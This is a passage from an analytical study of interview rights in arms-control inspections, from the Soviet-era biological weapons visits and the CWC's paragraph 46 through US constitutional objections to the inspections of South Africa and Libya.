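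Kelly thought the visits uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed Pfizer commercially. As an inspector, however, he did not have to answer to its shareholders. The company had to take the risk on the basis of a joint statement that diplomats had written in Moscow, and it could hardly know in advance what a visiting microbiologist would learn from talking to its staff. The Western European Union's member states had at least planned a tribunal for firms in this position.

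Evans Medical, in Liverpool, had a much easier time in March. It had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the 1990–91 Gulf War, but the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. A joint team from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company handle requests for access, and it satisfied the Russians without much difficulty. This single case suggests that advice and preparation can reduce the problem, but it does not prove that companies have nothing to fear.

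The reaction was far stronger in the United States, where the visits alarmed the pharmaceutical industry. Kelly wrote that the industry was still feeling the shock in 2002.

### Why British ministers gave different numbers

British ministers gave Parliament two counts of the visits that appear to conflict. In April 1994 Douglas Hogg said that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia since the 1992 agreement, according to Hansard (1994). Tony Lloyd, another Foreign Office minister, said four in a 1999 answer. Hogg's count began in November 1992, the month of the inquiry at Pasechnik's institute, which Kelly treats separately from the visits. Excluding that inquiry brings Hogg's total to four as well. Hogg also dated the next visits to September 1993, but Lloyd and Kelly both put them in October, so September was probably a mistake.

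Lloyd would not name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but Kelly later named them. Neither minister included the 1991 visits, which came before the agreement.

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater (Pennsylvania) |
| November 1992 | American and British observers | The institute in Leningrad, by then St Petersburg |
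| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February to March 1994 | Russian | Pfizer at Vigo, Pfizer at Groton, Plum Island (New York) |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

Over the whole period, the two sides made nearly equal numbers of visits, although the inquiry began because one side had broken a treaty. American and British officials made nine visits in Russia, to seven sites. Soviet and Russian officials made eight, seven in the United States and one in Britain.

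### Reciprocity as a weakness and a support

In his first lesson, Kelly argued that the United States and Britain really wanted a challenge inspection, which by its nature is not reciprocal. By insisting on return visits, the Soviet Union shifted attention away from its own programme and was able to make accusations in reply. American and British confidence in the process then began to erode.

Kelly also admitted that reciprocity kept the visits going. It gave Moscow something to show at home, and it probably made the visits easier to accept for institute directors shocked at having to open secret buildings to foreigners. He thought tougher negotiators might have avoided it by rebutting the unfounded allegations. That seems optimistic, because the Soviet side could have cancelled the invitation at any time. Gorbachev's original invitation had asked for nothing in return, but the Soviet side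 demanded reciprocity before the first visit.

The United States' own behaviour also suggests that it needed reciprocity. The January 1994 visits to Russia ended on the 21st, after teams had found evidence of past weapons work and had repeatedly run into limits on access. This was hardly the positive outcome that the American official had demanded in 1992, but the Russians still arrived at their first American site on 15 February.

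The three countries also never settled how to balance the visits. The agreement provided for rounds of four visits in each country, but it never made clear whether visits by Russia would balance those by the United States and Britain together or by each separately. Either way, there would have been more suspicious sites in Russia than Russia could plausibly find in the other two countries.

The visitors learned more from defectors than from interviews. Pasechnik's information guided the choice of sites in 1991, and Alibekov's helped the later teams judge what they heard, much as Hussein Kamel's defection transformed the inspections in Iraq. A defector can speak without an official in the room and does not have to return to work the next day, conditions that no reciprocal agreement can provide.

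The diplomats last met in October 1995 and made no progress. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. Kelly blamed Russian secrecy for much of the failure, but he also thought all three governments had lost the will to continue. Other business with Russia seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed.

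The visits support the weaker claim, that uncoerced states accept only narrow, supervised interviews, better than the 1992 statement does. In that statement, the three governments agreed to wider access. Within two years they had added requirements for authorised staff and agreed objectives, along with a two-day limit, and the military scientists remained out of reach. Fear of a hidden programme led to the demand for interviews, and both sides' need to protect secrets then restricted them, so the trade-off and selection explanations each account for part of what happened.

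### The draft protocol of 2001

While the three governments were visiting each other's laboratories, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention were considering inspections of all member states. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts to study ways of verifying the Convention. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) lists the 21 measures the experts examined, including interviewing people on site. Their criteria for each measure included whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work and how it would affect commercial secrets.

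In April 1992 India proposed that inspection teams could arrive unannounced at any site, declared or undeclared, and "interview any of the workers in the establishment". Nobody was forcing India to open its laboratories, and the rule would have applied to India too. But a working paper at a technical meeting commits a government to very little, and a delegation can safely propose something it expects others to block.

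The experts reported in 1993 that some combinations of measures could be useful. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 and took 24 sessions (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022). By 2001 the draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 210-page compromise to try to settle the disputes (Rissanen, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, 2001).

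Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, compared the compromise text of the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with the earlier draft. Under the compromise, an inspectorate would have made between 60 and 90 randomly selected visits a year to declared facilities, with no more than seven in any country. The host would have decided how much access visitors had to a facility and its information. If one state accused another of breaking the convention, a majority of the protocol's executive council could have ordered an investigation of a suspect facility. The accused state would then have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would still have made the final decision on access.

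This was much weaker than India's proposal or the 1992 joint statement. A government could have kept a particular scientist away from investigators and argued that it had the right to do so. Pearson and colleagues, who strongly supported the protocol, considered this a reasonable balance between effective investigations and the host's interests.

The United States disagreed, and in July 2001 its ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote him arguing that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons" and that the protocol would do little to deter cheats. Seven years earlier, Pearson records, Mahley had told a conference that the protocol's measures should help strengthen the convention.

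Washington also worried about exposing secret work on defences against biological weapons, and the drug and biotechnology industries feared for their trade secrets, as Revill and colleagues note. Kelly listed the reaction of Pfizer and its trade association to the Russian visits as one reason for the rejection. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, thought the chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes a right to interview staff, partly out of a historical guilt that drug companies did not feel.

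The American objections that the protocol was too weak to catch anyone and too intrusive for honest companies could both be true. A government with a secret programme would use its final say on access to hide it, while a law-abiding company under pressure to appear open might show visitors more than it wanted to. A country that expected its own companies to be honest would therefore expose them to this risk and gain little ability to catch violators elsewhere.

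The American rejection ended the talks, but other states also had doubts. In May 2001 China and six other states called for negotiations to resume on the bracketed draft, and Revill and colleagues think that other major powers shared some of the American concerns.

The members never cancelled the 1994 mandate for a protocol. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), from newer talks that also cover verification, leaves that mandate untouched, and CBW Events (2026) describes delegates still negotiating the text of a decision. Meanwhile, some states have invited others to look at their laboratories. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes these peer reviews as non-binding and flexible, with the host choosing which aspects of its work the guests assess. Guests can question scientists on these visits but have no right to an answer.

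### Headcounts in the annual declarations

Members of the convention do exchange some information about people. The Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) contains the forms they agreed to fill in each year. For every facility that devotes a substantial part of its resources to defence against biological weapons, a government reports the total staff, how many are military and civilian, and how many are scientists, engineers, technicians or administrators. It also reports the scientific disciplines represented and the approximate number of contractors. The forms do not include a list of employees.

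The form includes a list of the facility's publicly available papers from the previous 12 months, with their authors, which gives some staff names indirectly. Inspectors could use these to build a partial staff list, but it would leave out anyone whose work was too secret to publish. The 1946 form for Japanese laboratories, which listed section heads, was more useful for finding people to question.

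Compliance has been patchy. CBW Events (2022) reported that 95 states, about half of the convention's members, had submitted declarations so far that year, already a record. A declaration can also omit a project. Another chapter in the VERTIC yearbook cites diplomatic sources as saying that the United States had not declared some of the biodefence research that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001.

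Inspectors may learn very little from even an honest headcount. In the 1992 joint statement, Russia reported halving the staff of its military biological programmes. It gave no starting number and no names, so the Americans and British could not check the cut or ask the people who had left what they were doing. Ten years later Kelly was more worried about those who had stayed, because many of the senior directors involved in Biopreparat's illegal work were still running its institutes.

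## The Chemical Weapons Convention's limited right to interview, and the American constitutional objections

While negotiators were failing to agree on inspections for biological weapons, chemical companies were already admitting inspectors who had a right to question their staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. They visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, because many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons. The United States, Russia and China all ratified the convention in 1997, though nobody could have forced them to accept inspections.

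### One disputed question

Paragraph 46 in Part II of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors "the right to interview any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts, with representatives of the inspected state present. Inspectors may ask only for information that the inspection needs, and the state must supply it.

Suppose Norhaven is a chemical plant instead of a chip fab, and Ilse Varga runs a line there that makes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and can also be made into mustard gas. Inspectors arrive to check the plant's declared output and ask to speak to her. An official sits in on the interview. The inspectors ask how much the line produced in March, and she tells them. Then they ask where she and thirty colleagues spent seven months last year.

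The official objects, as the rule allows, that the question has nothing to do with the plant's output. The head of the inspection team replies that it is relevant because people who know how to run this line may have been building another one elsewhere. The inspectors must then put the question to the government in writing, and the government answers, perhaps that Varga was on a training course. If the government refuses to let her be interviewed or to let a question be answered, the team may record the refusal, with any explanation, in the part of its report on the state's cooperation.

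Once the question is in writing, Varga is no longer involved. The inspectors then deal with officials, much as they did under START, and paragraph 46 sets no deadline for the reply. An inspection at the least sensitive class of plant lasts only 24 hours unless both sides extend it, so the inspectors could leave before the answer comes.

The right is still useful. Most questions at a chemical plant are routine, and a government that objected to all of them would look as if it had something to hide. Until someone objects, the inspectors can question an employee they have chosen, hear her account in her own words, and ask her to explain anything that sounds odd. START's inspectors could not do that with a missile technician. However, the inspectors may have to rely on an interpreter arranged by the inspected state, since the annex lists interpretation for interviews among the services the state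 must provide.

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* calls paragraph 46 a "limited right" and notes that individuals at a facility are not absolutely required to answer. The state must still give inspectors the information they need, and according to the analysis, any failure to let staff answer, whatever the reason, will almost certainly go into the inspectors' report.

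### Suspected cheating and alleged attacks

Visits like the one to Norhaven are routine, but a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory, declared or not. Questions about missing staff would matter most in these inspections, yet the right to interview is weaker in them. Under Part X of the annex, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may do inside the site and what information they receive. According to the American analysis, this allows the inspected state to negotiate restrictions on interviews as well as on samples, documents and photographs.

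The timetable also gives people a chance to leave. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows the accused state up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check some of the vehicles coming out, but they may not inspect people or their private cars, so Varga could drive home past them on the first evening. Before the inspectors go in, the hosts tell them which staff are available.

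Part X also contains the clause that American lawyers later disputed. It requires the accused state to allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking account of any constitutional obligations on property rights or searches and seizures. The state may also take measures to protect national security, but it may not use either exception to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way. In Varga's case, it might show the inspectors travel records instead of allowing an interview. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how states and inspectors would negotiate over interviews.

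Inspectors have much more freedom when they investigate an alleged chemical attack. Part XI lets them interview people who may have been exposed, eyewitnesses, medical staff, and others who treated or came into contact with the victims. It also gives them access to hospitals, refugee camps and other places they consider relevant. The interview clause does not mention a government representative, but this does not guarantee privacy, because the general rules in Part II let the inspected state observe everything the team does unless a later part differs.

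| Question | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection | Alleged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom? | Any employee of the facility: fairly wide | Open to negotiation | Victims, witnesses, medical staff and their contacts: wide |
| About what? | Facts the inspection needs: narrow | Facts that bear on the accusation: narrow | The alleged attack |
| Where? | In effect, at the plant: narrow | In effect, at the site: narrow | Hospitals, camps and other relevant places: wide |
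| With whom present? | Government representatives: narrow | Government representatives: narrow | Clause silent, but the state may observe |
| What follows a refusal? | The team may note it: narrow | The report assesses cooperation, and the state must try to answer the suspicion another way | Nothing specific to interviews |

The widest interview right therefore covers people who saw or suffered an attack, but not a chemist who made the gas elsewhere. This helps to explain why states agreed to this right, since a nurse's account of her patients' symptoms reveals little about a state's military secrets.

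Paragraph 46 contradicts the strong claim that peers never grant each other interview rights. The weaker claim, that they grant only narrow and supervised rights, fits the paragraph well on four of the five questions. It fits badly on the first, because the host has no say in which employee the inspectors ask for, short of an open refusal. It is a little surprising that the rights are so narrow, because the inspectors are international civil servants, and the team for a challenge inspection cannot include nationals of either the accusing or the accused state. If states had mainly been worried about a rival's spies, they might have given neutral inspectors broader rights.

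### Henkin's question in 1958

American lawyers had been thinking about such a rule long before any treaty contained one. In *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*, Louis Henkin of Columbia University imagined that the Senate had approved a disarmament agreement and international inspectors were working across the United States, and asked what the Constitution would let them do. He drew partly on the study Melman was editing at the same university. He also asked whether Congress could make Americans answer the inspectors' questions.

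Henkin expected most of an inspection system to fit within the Constitution, except for entering people's homes without a warrant, which might have required an amendment. According to *Henkin*, Stein's (1961) review of the book, the analysis covered direct interrogation of both officials and private citizens. Congress would need to pass immunity statutes so that people could not refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. Henkin thought that the ordinary citizen would find arms control no more burdensome than the existing controls on narcotics, liquor, firearms or "filled milk", which is milk with its fat replaced by vegetable oil.

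He also preferred that the federal government do the compelling. If it regulated its own citizens and then answered to the international body, the United States would avoid most of the new legal problems that arise when foreigners exercise authority over Americans directly. Congress took roughly this approach forty years later.

A federal statute already lets American district courts order a person to give evidence for use in a foreign or international tribunal, although the person can still withhold legally privileged information. The statute would probably not cover an inspection team, which is not a tribunal, but Congress could write a similar one that lets an American judge order testimony for inspectors.

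Henkin worried more about protecting secrets than about constitutional law. *International Inspection* (1959) quotes his remark that there was "an air of unreality, redolent of Utopia" in assuming that foreigners could move freely through American installations. An agreement that broad might have required the United States to give up most security classification, and with it many prosecutions for espionage. This objection was political, and an immunity statute could not resolve it.

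### Searches without a warrant

By the time the convention came before the Senate, it faced four constitutional objections. The most familiar was based on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Asking someone a question is neither a search nor a seizure as long as the person is free to leave. The amendment affects interviews mainly because inspectors have to enter the plant before they can talk to anyone.

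The government could not rely on a treaty to override the amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court set aside the military convictions of two civilian women who had killed their husbands on American bases abroad. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation could free Congress or the president from the Constitution's restraints.

David Koplow's *Arms Control Inspection* (1988) sorted the verification methods then under discussion into those the United States could carry out freely, those that would need some kind of warrant, and those it could not carry out at all. Koplow wanted negotiators to use the Fourth Amendment as a guide to what to propose, so he was less opposed to inspections than the last group might suggest. Edward Tanzman, a lawyer at Argonne National Laboratory, argued the same year that warrantless inspections were constitutional. The Supreme Court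 already allowed officials to inspect gun dealers and mines without warrants, on the theory that anyone who enters a closely regulated trade expects such inspections.

That theory is harder to apply to everyone who handles chemicals. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 10,000 American sites fell into the convention's broadest category, which covers many organic chemicals that nobody has used as weapons. The owner of a dye works might reasonably see his position as different from a gun dealer's.

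Administrative warrants were an easier solution for routine inspections. In 1978 the Court had required workplace-safety inspectors to get a warrant when an owner turned them away, but it let judges issue one without evidence of wrongdoing if a neutral plan had picked the business for inspection. The convention suits this kind of warrant quite well. In the broadest category, for instance, the OPCW selects plants at random, using software and published weighting factors.

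A challenge inspection starts from one government's suspicion of another rather than from such a plan, and criminal warrants are meant for suspicions about a particular site. To get such a warrant, American officials would need to show a judge probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Most of the evidence for this would have to come from the accusing state. That state must include the grounds for its concern in its request, but China, for example, might be reluctant to give an American court its best intelligence about an American laboratory.

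The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* accepted this structure while the implementing law was still a bill. It concluded that inspections would be constitutional if the government first obtained the owner's consent, an administrative warrant or a criminal warrant, and that none of these would be needed in an emergency.

Tanzman and the law professor Barry Kellman also suggested letting victims of an unconstitutional inspection sue the federal government for damages. Rotunda (2017), in an article that first appeared in 1998, replied that money cannot cure a Fourth Amendment violation. If it could, he argued, courts would not need the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. He was right that a promise of compensation does not make an illegal search legal. But damages were meant to deal with mistakes,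 and could do so alongside a warrant requirement.

### Answers that could send someone to prison

The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to give evidence against themselves. It applies to interviews more directly than the rule on searches does, because a truthful answer about chemical weapons could be a confession. The American law implementing the convention made it a serious crime for anyone in the country to develop or possess such weapons.

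Paragraph 46 avoids the problem because it does not compel anyone to answer. The American analysis of the convention states expressly that this protects staff members' Fifth Amendment rights. Companies cannot claim the same protection, so Varga's employer could have to hand over production records that she would be entitled not to discuss.

A stronger treaty might require a weapons scientist to talk. Henkin's immunity statutes would then apply. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the government can force a witness to testify if it promises not to use the testimony, or anything it learns from the testimony, to prosecute that witness. It can still prosecute on independent evidence. The Constitution therefore permits compelled interviews, but they may make it very hard to convict the people who know most. Inspectors would usually accept that gladly, because they want to find out what happened.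 Occupied Germany's Law No. 25 contained a similar bargain over past weapons work.

Immunity from prosecution in the United States does not prevent prosecution abroad. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a witness could not refuse to answer solely because he feared prosecution by a foreign country. The witness was suspected of having hidden his wartime past when he immigrated, and feared prosecution in Lithuania, Israel or Germany. An engineer questioned by an international team would have more reason to worry than most witnesses, because the team might send her answers to a headquarters that serves more than 190 governments. A treaty that compelled interviews could limit how member states used the answers, but without such a limit the Constitution would give her very little protection.

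### Trade secrets

Companies worried at least as much that their staff might reveal trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment, which protects witnesses from self-incrimination, also forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as such property. If an inspector learned a company's process from one of its engineers and a competitor ended up with it, the company could argue that the government had taken its property by letting the inspector in. Pfizer had resisted Russian visitors out of the same fear.

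This objection differs from the first two because the Constitution provides the remedy. The government may take property if it pays compensation, so a takings claim could make it pay for an inspection but would not prevent the inspection. Rotunda's complaint about damages is therefore much weaker here.

Collecting the money could be difficult. A company may be able to trace a copied document, but it would be harder to prove that a rival learned something from an interview. If a process engineer mentions the right temperature for a reaction and a foreign rival improves its yield two years later, the rival could have got the temperature from a former employee or its own laboratory. The company would also have trouble suing the inspector, because the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors the immunities of diplomats, which only the OPCW's director-general can waive.

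The convention does offer some protection before any harm is done. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and in a challenge inspection they may not keep irrelevant material. An honest company would object to irrelevant questions to stop a conversation from drifting towards its recipes. The same objection could also be used to hide Varga's seven months, and an inspector in the room cannot easily tell which is happening.

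### Foreigners with federal power

In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), John Yoo thought that people arguing over warrants had missed a deeper problem, which was how the inspectors were appointed. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, though Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department fill lesser posts. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law. Inspectors from The Hague would search American businesses under a treaty that is federal law, though nobody in the American government would have appointed them.

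Yoo argues that the clause is meant to stop any one branch from controlling federal appointments and to keep those who wield public power answerable to the public. An American who resents a safety inspector can complain to a member of Congress, who can question the inspector's boss, but the owner of a dye works has no similar recourse against an inspector employed in The Hague. This concern about accountability is fair whether or not the constitutional argument is right, and it would apply to any international inspectorate, including one for chip factories.

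Yoo thought that ambiguities in the Court's decisions might offer ways to reconcile the convention with the Constitution. One reply to the constitutional objections is that the inspectors hold no federal power, because they only look, ask questions and report to an international body. If an owner refuses them entry, an American official asks an American judge for a warrant. Another reply, which lawyers were already making in the 1960s, is that the Constitution does not prevent the United States from letting foreign or international personnel carry out such functions on its territory.

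The first reply is especially strong for interviews. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the decision on which Yoo's argument largely rests, the Court struck down several powers of a federal election commission because Congress had appointed some of its members. It let the commission keep its merely investigative and informative powers, and interviewing an engineer is clearly a power of that kind. A court might be less willing to allow such powers to inspectors whom no American had chosen than to members chosen by Congress. But the objection would become serious only if a treaty let the inspectors themselves order someone to speak.

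Critics of a stronger biological weapons treaty later made the same arguments. According to a paper from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, many Americans who opposed an enforcement protocol believed it would violate the Appointments Clause and the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The protocol's final text let the host state make the final decision on access, which leaves little basis for these objections.

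### What Congress settled in 1998

The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. In testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, a constitutional scholar told a congressional subcommittee that changes to this legislation might correct the legal problems. He also warned that such technical issues should not distract from whether the treaty was a good idea.

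According to Yoo, the House version of the implementing bill provided for search warrants in challenge inspections but not in routine ones. The Senate version required the government to ask for the owner's consent first and to get an administrative warrant if the owner refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998 followed the Senate version. Under it, an owner can refuse consent without giving a reason. Officials must then go to a judge, and for a challenge inspection they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

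The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), a proposal published for comment, describes how inspections of private industry were meant to work. When the OPCW announced an inspection of a declared plant, the federal government would notify the owner in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The Commerce Department would lead the American team escorting the inspectors and apply for a warrant if the owner refused entry. This is close to the arrangement Henkin preferred, in which international inspectors request entry and American authorities compel it if necessary.

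The act dealt with trade secrets by letting companies sue the United States for property taken through the actions of international inspectors and for the unauthorised disclosure of confidential business information. It also barred the government from making anyone give up a constitutional right in connection with the convention as a condition of a federal contract or benefit, so officials could not have obtained advance consent to interviews by writing it into every defence contract.

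Inspections may not cover personnel, financial, pricing, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. The company declarations that the Bureau of Export Administration described concern quantities of chemicals and trade in them. Inspectors at an American plant can ask to speak to any employee, but they may therefore have no list of employees to choose from. If thirty engineers had been absent for seven months, the inspectors would have to find out some other way.

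The act also lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility on finding that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention does not provide for this. Part X lets a state protect national security by managing access, for instance by covering equipment or removing papers, but the state must still provide access within the perimeter. A president who refused a challenge inspection outright would therefore break the treaty, even though American law allows the refusal. Since interviews under the convention take place during inspections, the refusal would also prevent any interviews at the site. Any other member could pass an identical law, and the United States would have little basis for objecting.

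The law is less explicit about whether an employee may decline an interview. The better reading is that Varga's American counterpart can refuse for any reason, though her refusal would count against her government's record of cooperation. The government had told the Senate that individuals were not absolutely required to answer, and the act gives inspectors no power to subpoena anyone. A warrant would not help them either, because it authorises the search of a place and does not oblige anyone there to talk. A zealous prosecutor might still argue that a silent engineer impedes an inspection, since the House bill that Yoo described made it unlawful to refuse entry or to "disrupt, delay or otherwise impede an inspection", and the act contains a similar offence.

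The owner's consent is therefore separate from the employee's. A company's chief chemist can refuse to answer questions even after the company has admitted the inspectors, and a chemist who is willing to talk cannot let them in over the company's objection.

### The nuclear comparison

Congress used much the same design when it next had to admit international inspectors to private sites. In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, an agreement that gives the agency more information about nuclear activities and access to more places. As a recognised nuclear-armed state, the United States had no obligation to sign, but it wanted to show other countries that it would accept the same inconvenience, though not the same terms. Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009.

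The 2006 law also requires officials to seek the owner's consent and then a warrant, and it excludes personnel data unless the protocol requires it. But it limits inspectors to the activities that the protocol lists for each kind of location, such as looking around, taking environmental samples, measuring radiation and examining certain records. Interviews are not on the list, so on paper American nuclear workers are less exposed to international questioning than American chemical workers. Agency inspectors do talk to the people who show them around, and the agency can ask the government to clear up an inconsistency, but no provision entitles inspectors to choose an engineer and question her.

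The two arrangements also treat national security differently. For chemical inspections, the president's power to refuse exists only in American law. For nuclear inspections, the United States negotiated an exclusion into the protocol itself, covering activities of direct national security significance and the places and information associated with them. The agency agreed to this, so a refusal under the exclusion would not be a breach. This reaches nearly the same result more honestly, because the other side knows in advance what it is not getting. The United States could obtain the exclusion only because it was accepting inspections voluntarily, and states without nuclear weapons did not get it in their own protocols.

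### Which objections would stop an interview

Of the four objections, only the one about self-incrimination rules out a particular kind of interview, one in which the government compels an incriminating answer without granting immunity. Under the rule on searches, inspectors need consent or a warrant to enter a private plant, but not to talk in a hotel with a willing engineer. The trade-secret objection makes some interviews expensive. Even if a court accepted all of Yoo's argument, it would only require an American official to give the orders.

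The restrictions in paragraph 46 protect the state and, in part, the engineer's employer, and the constitutional objections do not explain them. The Constitution does not require that a government official sit in on an interview, or that the government be able to object to a question the engineer is willing to answer. The right to stay silent belongs to the engineer, who might prefer a lawyer, or nobody, to an official from the Commerce Department. The restrictions reflect the concern about secrecy that Henkin thought more striking than any legal barrier, and a country with no bill of rights would have the same reasons to want them.

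American negotiators could therefore offer private, voluntary interviews without amending the Constitution, although secrecy and export-control laws would limit what some engineers could tell a foreigner. They could not promise that a named person would agree to talk. If another government insisted on answers, Congress would have to provide for something like a deposition, in which an American official would subpoena the engineer, grant her immunity and ask her the inspectors' questions with her lawyer present. That would probably satisfy all four objections, but the inspectors would have to rely on the government they suspect to get truthful answers from its own citizen.

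## States that opened their programmes by choice or under pressure, 1993 to 2026

In 1993, inspectors in South Africa could count on the government's help because it wanted its engineers to talk. It had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and now needed to convince outsiders that none were left.

### South Africa

President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament on 24 March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs, started on a seventh and dismantled them all. IAEA inspectors had been checking the country's nuclear material since late 1991, shortly after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons. South Africa had declared its highly enriched uranium to the inspectors but had not told them what it had been for.

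De Klerk invited the IAEA to examine South Africa's former weapons programme, and the agency added nuclear-weapons specialists to its team. The government let the inspectors go anywhere at any time, within reason. This was much more access than the country's safeguards agreement required, which lets the IAEA check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The inspectors met staff of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had enriched the uranium, and of Armscor, the state arms company that had built the bombs.

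The inspectors needed South Africa's former programme staff because the government had destroyed the bomb designs and most of the programme's technical papers before de Klerk's speech. The enrichment plant's operating records survived, and the inspectors used them to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced. Each bomb had contained about 55 kilograms, so a fairly small error in the estimate could have hidden enough uranium for another bomb. The plant had run unevenly, with a long stoppage after a chemical accident in 1979, and its former operators could explain gaps that were hard to interpret from the logbooks alone.

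In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign of missing uranium or of a continuing weapons programme. Its account relied partly on people who had worked for the same state all along, but the inspectors could check their statements against the uranium records.

De Klerk's government had strong reasons to be candid about its nuclear weapons programme. It expected to hand over power after elections in April 1994, and without a full account foreign governments would have wondered whether someone had kept a bomb. South Africa also wanted a normal place in nuclear diplomacy, and in 1995 it regained the seat on the IAEA's board that it had lost in 1977.

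Foreign pressure does not explain South Africa's 1993 disclosure well. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions in July 1991, on the day South Africa joined the NPT. The prospect of relief may have encouraged South Africa to join, but by 1993 Washington had little relief left to offer, and the remaining UN arms embargo was about apartheid. The decision to let inspectors question the bomb-makers was therefore largely voluntary, and it was unilateral, as voluntary rollback usually is.

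### Libya's scientists and their suppliers

Libya made a similar announcement on 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. It had spent years trying to enrich uranium with equipment from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had helped build Pakistan's bomb. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya went beyond what its agreements required and gave inspectors prompt, unrestricted access to the "locations, information and individuals" they considered necessary.

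The inspectors interviewed Libyan scientists. The same person had run the programme since 1995, so one witness could describe most of the period that mattered. In other countries, the inspectors talked to members of Khan's network who had sold Libya its equipment.

The agency called a state's statement "consistent" if it agreed with everything else the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if nothing contradicted it but there was too little evidence to confirm it. It called Libya's account of its early centrifuge work, which a foreign expert had led until 1992, "not inconsistent". Inspectors had interviewed people involved, but Libya could produce only limited documents. The agency called Libya's account of its later order for 10,000 centrifuges "consistent" because inspectors could compare the interviews with equipment, environmental samples, and payment and shipping papers. Interviews were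 useful in both cases, but they left the agency less certain when it had little else to check them against.

Even Libya, which was unusually open, gave the agency an incomplete timeline in December 2003. It left out attempts to obtain designs for a small heavy-water plant and other nuclear facilities. Two people who had worked for one of Libya's foreign suppliers told the agency about these attempts. When the inspectors asked, Libya acknowledged having sought information about a heavy-water plant but said the attempt had not got very far. The omission may have been an oversight, since the events were more than ten years old, but the inspectors discovered it only because they could talk to people whom Libya did not control.

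Inspectors could not talk to Khan himself, the person who knew most about the network. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he had been under house arrest since 2004 and that Pakistan kept him off limits to the agency, although Western officials feared that his secrets had spread beyond North Korea, Iran and Libya. Nobody was prepared to compel Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT, and was an important American partner in Afghanistan.

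Libya's candour brought quick rewards. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, and noted that it had acquired documents on designing and making nuclear weapons (UN Security Council, 2004). But the board asked the agency's head to report this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", according to the Arms Control Association, and the Council responded with praise. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions later that year.

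It is harder to judge how free Libya's choice was. Matooq Mohamed Matooq, the former head of its nuclear programme, signed the Additional Protocol in March 2004. Arab News' *Libya Signs Accord for Surprise Nuke Checks* reports him as saying that the government was signing willingly, to establish a new relationship with the rest of the world. Some earlier events support this claim. The Security Council had lifted its own sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing three months before the announcement, and Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons as early as 1999.

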